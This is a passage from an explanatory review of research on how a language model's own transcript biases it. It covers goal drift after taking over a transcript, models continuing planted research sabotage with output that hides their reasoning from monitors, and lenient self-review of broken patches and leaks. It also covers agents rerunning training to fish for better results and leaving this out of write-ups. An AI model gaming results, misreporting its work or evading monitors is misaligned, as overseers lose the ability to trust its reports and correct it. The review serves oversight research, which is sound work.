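The researchers count the unsold shares as drift because the system prompt explicitly required agents to use their whole budget, including shares they already held. This is a fair measure of failure but poor evidence that the models had adopted GPT-4o-mini's goal, since their new purchases went the other way. The prompt's wording also caused some of the failure. GPT-5-mini kept to its assigned goal after the 30-step takeover, but not when the researchers left out the requirement about existing shares. Giving the models the same portfolio without the transcript would show how much of the drift comes from the text.

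A second simulation gave a similar result. Agents in a hospital emergency department had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to deviate noticeably from the insured-first rule. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. A queue also has no equivalent of old shares that the agent must remember to sell. But these experiments used only five runs each, compared with ten for the trading experiments.

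### The model's own record

The inherited transcript came from another model, but it appeared in the new model's turns, so the new model may have taken it for its own. Menon and colleagues also tested models on steps the models really had taken, and expected them to defer more. Each model maximised profit for 15 steps. Then, without telling the model, the researchers rewrote the system prompt at the top of the conversation to instruct it to keep emissions low. In the transcript, the model now appeared to have ignored its instructions for 15 steps.

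Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior is hard to explain with any account based on ownership. Without reasoning, it continued GPT-4o-mini's drift but immediately stopped following the pattern in its own 15-step record, the opposite of what we would expect if models were attached to their own actions. The result also doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the continuation account, because after 15 steps in pursuit of profit, another should be likely. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the two transcripts also differed in length, in the messages the agents received and in which goal the model had to return to.

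A model might resist drift because it gives its system prompt priority over everything else. To test this, the researchers put the profit goal in the system prompt and asked for low emissions in a user message straight after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, which may help explain why they resisted drift in other tests. But Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models nearly always did what the user asked.

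Several of the models that drifted still seemed able to identify the right goal. Dissonance and self-perception both predict some change in how an agent describes a goal it has acted against, so this is modest evidence against both theories. Reasoning usually reduced drift, as continuation and self-perception predict, but it didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the goal switch. The scores measure investments, not explanations, so they could miss an agent that made excuses for a purchase and then reversed it.

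### Standing by a failing investment

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, participants gave research money to one of two divisions of a company, learned how it had performed, and then divided more money between the two. They gave a division the most money when it was failing and they had chosen it themselves.

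This result is relevant to dissonance because the manager is personally responsible for the investment. Bad results conflict with having chosen the division, and the manager can reduce that conflict by insisting that the division will recover. A manager who takes over the investment from a predecessor sees the same losses but has no choice of their own to justify. The dissonance reading depends on the two managers reinvesting different amounts, since they would reinvest equally if only the money already spent mattered.

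In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran this experiment 2,000 times with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. In half of the trials, o4-mini chose which division received the first $10 million. In the other half, the prompt said that a predecessor had chosen. The model then divided another $20 million.

| Average given to the original division | It had done badly | It had done well |
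|---|---|---|
| o4-mini had chosen it | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor had chosen it | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini moved most of the money away from a division that did badly, whether the model or someone else had chosen it. It gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the choice itself, whereas cognitive dissonance theory predicts that it would give more.

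The difference is only about half a million dollars, and the instructions may explain it. The researchers emphasised responsibility by telling o4-mini that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which gave it a reason to be careful as well as to justify itself. The task was also a close copy of a famous experiment, which o4-mini may have recognised as an example of a mistake to avoid. Still, gpt-oss-120B didn't escalate in Bose's tests either, even when the prompt didn't name the experiment.

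In a second study, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment, and it never supported putting more money into a division that had done badly. Barkett and colleagues present this as rational, but the model supported moving money away from a failing division only 12.6% of the time, and away from a successful one 85.8% of the time. Either o4-mini gave poor advice or the scores don't mean what their labels suggest.

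The researchers then had two models discuss a failing investment over three rounds of messages. The pairs escalated in 46.2% of trials when one model was in charge and in 99.2% when they were equals. However, the published averages are inconsistent. The two groups put an average of 46.2% and 99.2% of the money, respectively, into one of the divisions, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the table gives 48.7%. Every trial also used a responsible investor and a bad outcome, so this study can't show whether responsibility made a difference.

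The final study produced escalation in one model, o4-mini. The prompt cast it as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years, held stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, o4-mini gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

The prompt supplied that executive's history, and the model had made none of the earlier choices. The stock options also gave the character a financial motive to back the division. The researchers compared the result only with an even split. They did not test a new executive or one without the options, so we can't tell which details mattered. The study shows that o4-mini can predict what a compromised executive would do. The model escalated after reading about somebody else's long attachment but not after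 making an actual choice itself, which fits the continuation account better than dissonance.

### Ten rounds of argument

An agent's context also fills up with documents, search results and other people's messages. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after an activity. In one activity, two models with opposing answers debated safety questions and moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let artists stage a loud protest without all the necessary permits. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its answer in 54.7% of cases.

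This figure often measures how far GPT-5 moved away from its own words. Each model had instructions to argue for its own view, so GPT-5's early turns should have defended the answer it later gave up. If its own turns had been the main influence, GPT-5 should have kept that answer. But its later turns may have contained concessions, which could have helped change the final answer.

A second activity gives a rough way to separate the two influences. One model tried to persuade the other using a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 changed its answer in 61% to 73% of these cases, depending on the technique, which is more often than in the two-sided debate. Arguing for its own side in the debate may have helped it hold its position. But DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer slightly less often under persuasion than in debate (38% to 42%, against 44%), and GPT-OSS-120B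 changed about as often in both. The persuaders' instructions also differed from the debaters', so the comparison is inconclusive.

Models changed their answers less when nobody was arguing with them. On political questions, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading and summarising long political texts, and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. When they researched the same texts online instead, they changed only 1.7% and 10.8%. All six models changed fewer answers after research than after reading. According to Geng and colleagues, research agents tend to collect short excerpts and write brief summaries, so their contexts contained less of the original text and relatively more of the model's own writing. This is weak evidence that other people's words caused most of the change, although the research contexts were probably also shorter.

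The general outlook of a long text seems to affect a model's answers even to questions the text barely discusses. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers, and it changed just as many when the researchers hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. The continuation account predicts this effect if the model treats the text as evidence about the kind of speaker it should be.

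These experiments don't isolate the effect of the model's own turns. That would require replaying the debates twice, once with only GPT-5's arguments blanked out and once with only its opponent's. Some answers might also have changed just because the model answered the question twice, especially since the researchers chose questions on which models disagree.

### Starting partway through misconduct

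Developers also test whether a model will continue misconduct that it finds in its own transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests by outside researchers in which the model worked as an AI research agent. The transcript already contained small actions that compromised the research, and the researchers counted how often the model actively continued to compromise it.

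| Model | Actively continued |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |

When Mythos Preview wasn't given such a transcript, the testers found no case in which it compromised safety research. The transcript therefore made this behavior more likely, though in most cases the model still didn't continue. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the three models and continued most often, so greater capability doesn't by itself remove the effect. The fall from 12% to 7% between versions suggests that training can reduce it.

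When Mythos Preview did continue, its output was inconsistent with its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. A monitor with access only to the output could have missed what the model was doing.

Anthropic points out that a model would encounter such a transcript in real use only if it had started the misconduct itself, so these percentages don't estimate how often such misconduct would occur. The test setting may also have affected the results, since Mythos Preview correctly distinguished real transcripts from test ones 78% of the time when asked. A model may also detect edits to its turns, and Wang and colleagues warn that this could undermine any safety test that relies on planted text. The model might then behave better because it doesn't attribute the misconduct to itself, or worse because it treats the situation as fiction.

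All four accounts allow for some continuation of earlier misconduct, so a better test of whether it matters that the misconduct was the model's own would be to attribute it to another agent while leaving it in the same turns. It would also help to count how often the model reports or repairs the damage, because an agent that stops without doing either leaves the problem in place.

### Removing the assistant's side of the history

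A developer can weaken a transcript's influence by deleting or shortening parts of it. Huang and colleagues tested whether this makes answers worse in real chat conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered users' messages with the full history and with several shorter versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which answers were better.

| What the model read | Compared with the full history |
|---|---|
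| All the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| The previous exchange and the new message | Often about as good |
| All the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, but equally on topic |
| Only the new message | Much worse |

Using summaries or only the previous exchange cut the context to about an eighth of its full length. This did little harm, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Summaries also made the models' answers about a quarter shorter, because the models repeated less of what they had already said. Removing a model's own earlier replies from its context often made no clear difference to quality.

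Keeping the model's earlier replies in the conversation can also cause problems. In one conversation, a user with code for UMAP, a method of plotting complicated data, asked to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for cases like this, and it flagged 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user wanted something else.

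The researchers tested whether long contexts in general cause these problems by replacing the assistant turns before 96 of the flagged replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 problems reappeared, which makes length an unlikely cause. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in its context. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with its original history.

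Removing the model's earlier replies recovered only part of the accuracy lost when users revealed maths problems piece by piece. Li and colleagues found much the same when they blanked replies. Removing replies can also delete something the user is referring to, so Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep them. The classifier preserved over 99% of the performance of the full history but still used 87% of the tokens, losing most of the possible saving.

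These were chat conversations, and removing earlier turns can do more harm when the model is acting as an agent. An agent may resend an email if its transcript no longer shows that the email was sent, or repeat a repair if the record of its failure is gone. Developers therefore need to keep a record of the agent's actions and their results, even if they remove its commentary.

A summary of an agent's history can mislead the agent if it leaves out the reasons for a conclusion. Suppose an agent writes a page on why a fault might be in the payment code, and the summary records only that the fault is in the payment code. The agent will read that guess as a finding at every later step. If the summary recorded which claims the agent had tested and which it had only assumed, the agent could decide how much to rely on each.

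## Models that review their own work

Developers often ask a model to check what it has just produced. A coding agent may write a change to a program and then rate it before a person accepts it. An agent that handles email may have to judge whether a message is safe to send. The model has already read the task and the code, so answering one more question takes little extra computation. Checking an answer can also be easier than getting it right the first time. GPT-4, for example, rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues repeated them in new conversations.

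A reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes the author missed. A model that defers to its own work will tend to approve its own bad patches, and the developer will wrongly believe the check worked.

### Rating the same patch in different places

Khullar and colleagues tested how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI review code and actions taken with software tools. Each model rated work in three formats. In the fresh-context format, the user started a new conversation by presenting the work and asking for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the work appeared in an assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

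Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as the model's own. Tests for this bias keep the work visible in every format and change only where it appears, whereas measuring deference requires hiding an earlier answer.

The main coding test used problems that users had reported in real software projects. The researchers chose problems that an older model had failed to solve, so that plausible but broken patches would be common. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

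The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = P(working > broken) + ½ × P(working = broken)

Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it had just written the patch in the same turn. It therefore put about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100, respectively, in the wrong order.

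GPT-5's ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so a higher pass mark would reject more working patches along with the broken ones. If every rating had risen by two points, GPT-5's AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have corrected for the increase by raising the pass mark by two points.

The score of 0.99 is surprisingly high. A model that could tell its working patches from its broken ones this well without running them could avoid many failures by writing several patches and keeping the best. The exact figures may not apply to other code, but the drop in score is still informative because the patches were the same in each format.

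In another test, where every patch was unsafe, reviewers in one setting were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work. The bias also affected actions other than writing code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the model itself had leaked the document. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

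### The model's own code and somebody else's

Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, and it still scored 0.99 in both formats when those patches were placed in its own turn. Across the coding tests, the bias was generally strongest when a model rated work it had actually produced.

The inflated ratings seem to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the patch appears in an assistant turn. GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately in a user turn, so a preference for its own style can't be the whole cause. Nor can the position, because Claude rated GPT-5's patches accurately in an assistant turn. A harsher tone in the fresh-context prompt is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have lowered the ratings of other models' work too.

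This is some of the better evidence for commitment in Kiesler's sense, which requires a model's own acts to influence it more than a stranger's do. But it also fits the continuation account. After an assistant has written code in its usual style, a favourable rating may be the most likely next line, while code in an unfamiliar style is weaker evidence of what that assistant would say about it. Khullar and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

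The comparison between authors may be flawed. According to an appendix, reviewers in these tests were told that another model had produced the work, but the previous-turn prompt printed in the paper contains no such statement. If the reviewers did read one, the statement itself might have removed the bias.

The pattern also has exceptions. In 200 scenarios involving scam emails, pop-up warnings and similar situations, models often rated risky actions as safer when they appeared in an assistant turn, even though none of the actions came from the reviewing model. The researchers left out cases where a model denied having taken the action, which may have made the bias look larger. The effect was inconsistent for essays by other authors. In the paper's ranking, seven of the ten models were harsher on average toward essays presented as their own.

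### Why saved examples overrate a reviewer

Developers usually test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, because they can label the set once and reuse it. This can hide the model's tendency to defer to its own earlier answers, because the set doesn't include any of them.

Suppose a developer tests a reviewer on saved patches and finds that it scores broken ones about 4 out of 10 and working ones about 8. The developer then tells the agent to accept any patch that scores above 6. In use, the agent gives its own broken patches a 7 and accepts them. The test couldn't have revealed this because the reviewer hadn't written any of the saved patches.

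Putting the saved patches in an assistant turn doesn't solve the problem. Claude scored 0.99 on GPT-5's code, and from that result alone the format would have seemed harmless, but GPT-5 scored 0.92 or less on the same code in the same formats.

### A label that did almost nothing

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate an unsafe patch in a fresh context, telling them that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about its author. A given model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point out of ten across these conditions. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude test, however, attributing an answer to another model removed the bias.

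These results may be compatible, because the two teams labelled text in different places. Kumaran and colleagues relabelled an answer that apparently stayed in the assistant turn, while the other team labelled patches in a user turn. A label might cancel the influence of text in the model's own turn but be unable to give text elsewhere that influence. Researchers could test this directly by leaving a model's own patch in its turn and telling the model that someone else wrote it.

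It is also possible that Kumaran and colleagues' label had little effect, and that the warning sent with it removed the bias.

The tasks also differ. A model that is unsure of a town's latitude can do little except consider how reliable the speaker is, so a label could matter a lot. A reviewer can read a patch line by line, so knowing who wrote it adds little. Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas fit this explanation fairly well, because GPT-4o had no code to inspect and responded strongly to labels. But newer models responded much less to the same labels, so the kind of task can't be the only factor.

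### Longer reasoning, similar bias

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that added up a running sum, but it helped much less in code review. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when it rated risky code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

Given the running-sum results, the most likely explanation is that a reviewer can't start fresh in the same way. To update a sum, a model can look up the next number and add it without considering whether its earlier answers were good. A reviewer has to reread the work it is judging, so its reasoning begins with the text that causes the bias, and it may use the extra steps to find reasons why the patch is fine.

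However, Sinha and colleagues compared models that reasoned with models that didn't, while the code-review test compared different amounts of reasoning in one model. Perhaps a little reasoning provides most of the benefit and more adds nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 may also respond to reasoning differently from Qwen3.

In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning grew longer. The researchers suggest that long reasoning makes the interaction more off-policy. The software removes the reasoning after the model has written its patch, so the patch may be less like what the model would have written without reasoning first.

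The experiment tested only one of these explanations, that the amount of reasoning matters. Researchers could test the idea about starting afresh by having the reviewer solve the problem again in a new context, then compare its solution with the original patch. If that removed the bias and a longer reread of the patch did not, independent work would be the useful part of reasoning.

### A pilot experiment at Epoch AI

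In open-ended work, a reviewer has to decide whether to try again as well as give a score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and holds them to the standard it expects of employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

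A later round tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. A model could miss that standard for reasons other than reviewing its work badly.

GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot looks like a failure of self-review, but the model might have misread a colleague's experiment in the same way. To find out, Epoch AI would have to show it the same experiment once as its own and once in a fresh context. Without that comparison, the example shows that a recent model can overlook a flaw in its own work, but not why it did so.

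### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to report honestly on their own behaviour. In OpenAI's work on confessions, a model gives its answer and then writes a separate account of whether it behaved properly. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the training rewards honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, and the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour in tests.

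The reward for honesty should be separate from the reward for the task. If a model earns ten points by cheating on a task and would lose them by admitting it, training teaches it to hide the cheating. That incentive disappears if admitting it can only add points for honesty and never affects the ten points for the task. The model still has a reason to cheat, so confessions make misconduct easier to find but not necessarily rarer.

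This result complicates the evidence on self-attribution bias. A confession follows the model's own answer, the same arrangement that made reviewers lenient. If a trained model rarely omits its misbehaviour from a confession, training must be able to change at least part of that leniency. The evidence still lacks a comparison between a trained model's confession and the same model's review of its work in a fresh context.

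Models trained with a related method to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. So honest reporting can extend beyond the cases in training. But trainers can reward an honest confession only when they know what happened. If they miss a fault, they may reward the model for denying it.

*Split Personality Training* raises another concern, that the training could make the model's ordinary work worse because it changes the weights the model uses for that work. Its own method puts the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off during the model's main task, so training the adapter can't affect that task.

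### Starting a new conversation

A developer can move the model's work into the user turn of a new conversation without any new training. Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid this way. Their fresh-context format changed both the conversation and the turn, so it can't show which matters more. Tsui's work on the self-correction blind spot suggests that the turn matters for planted errors, but pasting a patch into a new user message in the same conversation would still leave the original in the assistant turn.

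Reviewing work in a new conversation takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the original one. When a conversation continues, software can reuse stored computations for text the model has already processed, but a model in a new conversation has to process the task and the work from the beginning. It may also lack the reasons behind an odd-looking choice.

The benefit in practice may be modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of real problems the reviewer found.

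| What the reviewer could read | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole original session | 27.1% |
| The finished work and the original instructions, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole original session and a first review, for a second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was reliably better than a second review in the same session, but not reliably better than a single ordinary review. An earlier version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over all the alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that the advantage over a single review came from one of three runs, and that another run's records might not be raw model output. The experiment may also underestimate the benefit of a new session, because the errors were planted and self-attribution bias tends to be weaker for text that a model didn't produce.

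A fresh context also can't supply knowledge or judgement that the model lacks. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had 11 models convert 60 short programs from Python 2, an obsolete version of the programming language, to Python 3. Twenty of the programs contained code that could give a different result after conversion without causing an error message. For example, 5/2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. The models changed the behaviour of these programs in 39.7% of attempts.

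In a separate call, the researchers gave each model the old and new code and asked whether both versions behaved the same way. They didn't mention that the model had written the new version. The models still approved 83 of their 262 faulty conversions, or 31.7%. Three models accounted for 70 of these approvals, while six models approved none.

One model approved all 25 of its faulty conversions. In one review, it correctly explained that the division sign works differently in the two versions of Python, then argued that the behaviour must be the same because the new code used the same sign. Deference to an earlier answer can't explain this mistake, because the earlier conversation wasn't in the model's context.

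### Asking a different model

A model reviewing another model's draft may not share the writer's mistakes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft in a new prompt that didn't name the model that wrote the draft. It then returned a final program, but could not run the code.

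| Author | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

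GPT-5.5's drafts were reviewed by Claude and by GPT-5.5 itself. Claude's reviews led to 21 more solved problems than GPT-5.5 had managed alone, and GPT-5.5's led to 15 more, so most of the gain didn't require a different model. The gain may have come from a second attempt at each problem rather than from finding mistakes, because a reviewer that returns a whole program can solve the problem afresh. Having GPT-5.5 solve each problem again without seeing its first draft would help separate these explanations.

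When the roles were reversed, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and fixed only three faulty ones. An independent reviewer is of little use if it is worse at the task than the author and can replace the author's work.

Claude working alone also solved two more problems than GPT-5.5 did with Claude as its reviewer, and cost about half as much. On these problems, a developer with access to both models would do better to have Claude write the code without a review.

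Different models can also make the same mistakes. In the Python experiment, Reddy and colleagues found a small group of programs on which at least eight of the 11 models failed, regardless of how the instructions were worded. On such programs, a second model would often add little protection unless it was better at reviewing the code than at writing it.

### Testing reviewers on their own output

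Moving the work or changing the reviewer may reduce self-attribution bias, but a developer still has to measure what remains. To do this, the developer should collect work that the agent really produced, find out which parts were good, and have the reviewer rate it in the same format as in normal use. The developer should then compare those ratings with ratings of the same work in a fresh context, and repeat the test when the model changes.

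Finding out what was good takes the most effort. Tests can do much of this for code, though the result depends on how they are designed. Reddy and colleagues counted a result as changed if a whole number such as 2 became the decimal 2.0, because other software may treat the two differently. Ignoring that distinction would have lowered the measured failure rate from 39.7% to about 26.7%.

Harmful actions are harder to test because they should be rare in normal use, and a developer can't wait for an agent to leak hundreds of documents to get enough examples. Simulations provide more examples, but a model may behave differently in them. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks and did not study long agent transcripts or software-generated summaries of them. The size of the bias in those conditions is unknown.

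### What a later explanation is worth

When an agent has done something questionable, the person overseeing it may ask what it did and why. How much the reply reveals depends on how often the agent admits to bad actions. Suppose that 10% of an agent's actions break a rule, and that it admits to 70% of those and wrongly confesses to 2% of its good actions. If the agent says that an action was fine, the chance that the action was bad falls from 10% to

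(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 3%.

If self-attribution bias reduces the admission rate to 20%, a denial lowers the chance of a mistake only to about 8%, while an admission still raises it to 53%. An overseer can therefore treat an admission as a good reason to investigate, but shouldn't treat a denial as clearance without knowing how often the agent admits its mistakes.

The reasons a model gives for its behavior need separate checking, because the model may invent them, as Claude did to explain a planted word. Such reasons can sound sincere and detailed without describing what caused the behavior.

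Even when the record contains the reasons, a model may leave them out of its write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a better way of training language models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

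Owen and Bye don't know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Self-attribution bias doesn't obviously explain it, because both models had correctly judged what the reruns would do. A fresh reviewer with only the write-ups would probably have missed the problem, so the overseer here needed the transcript, which a fresh context normally leaves out. The same was true when GPT-6 Astra attempted the task. It presented a method in its write-up without mentioning the published method it was based on, but the transcript showed that it had searched the code for that method by name.
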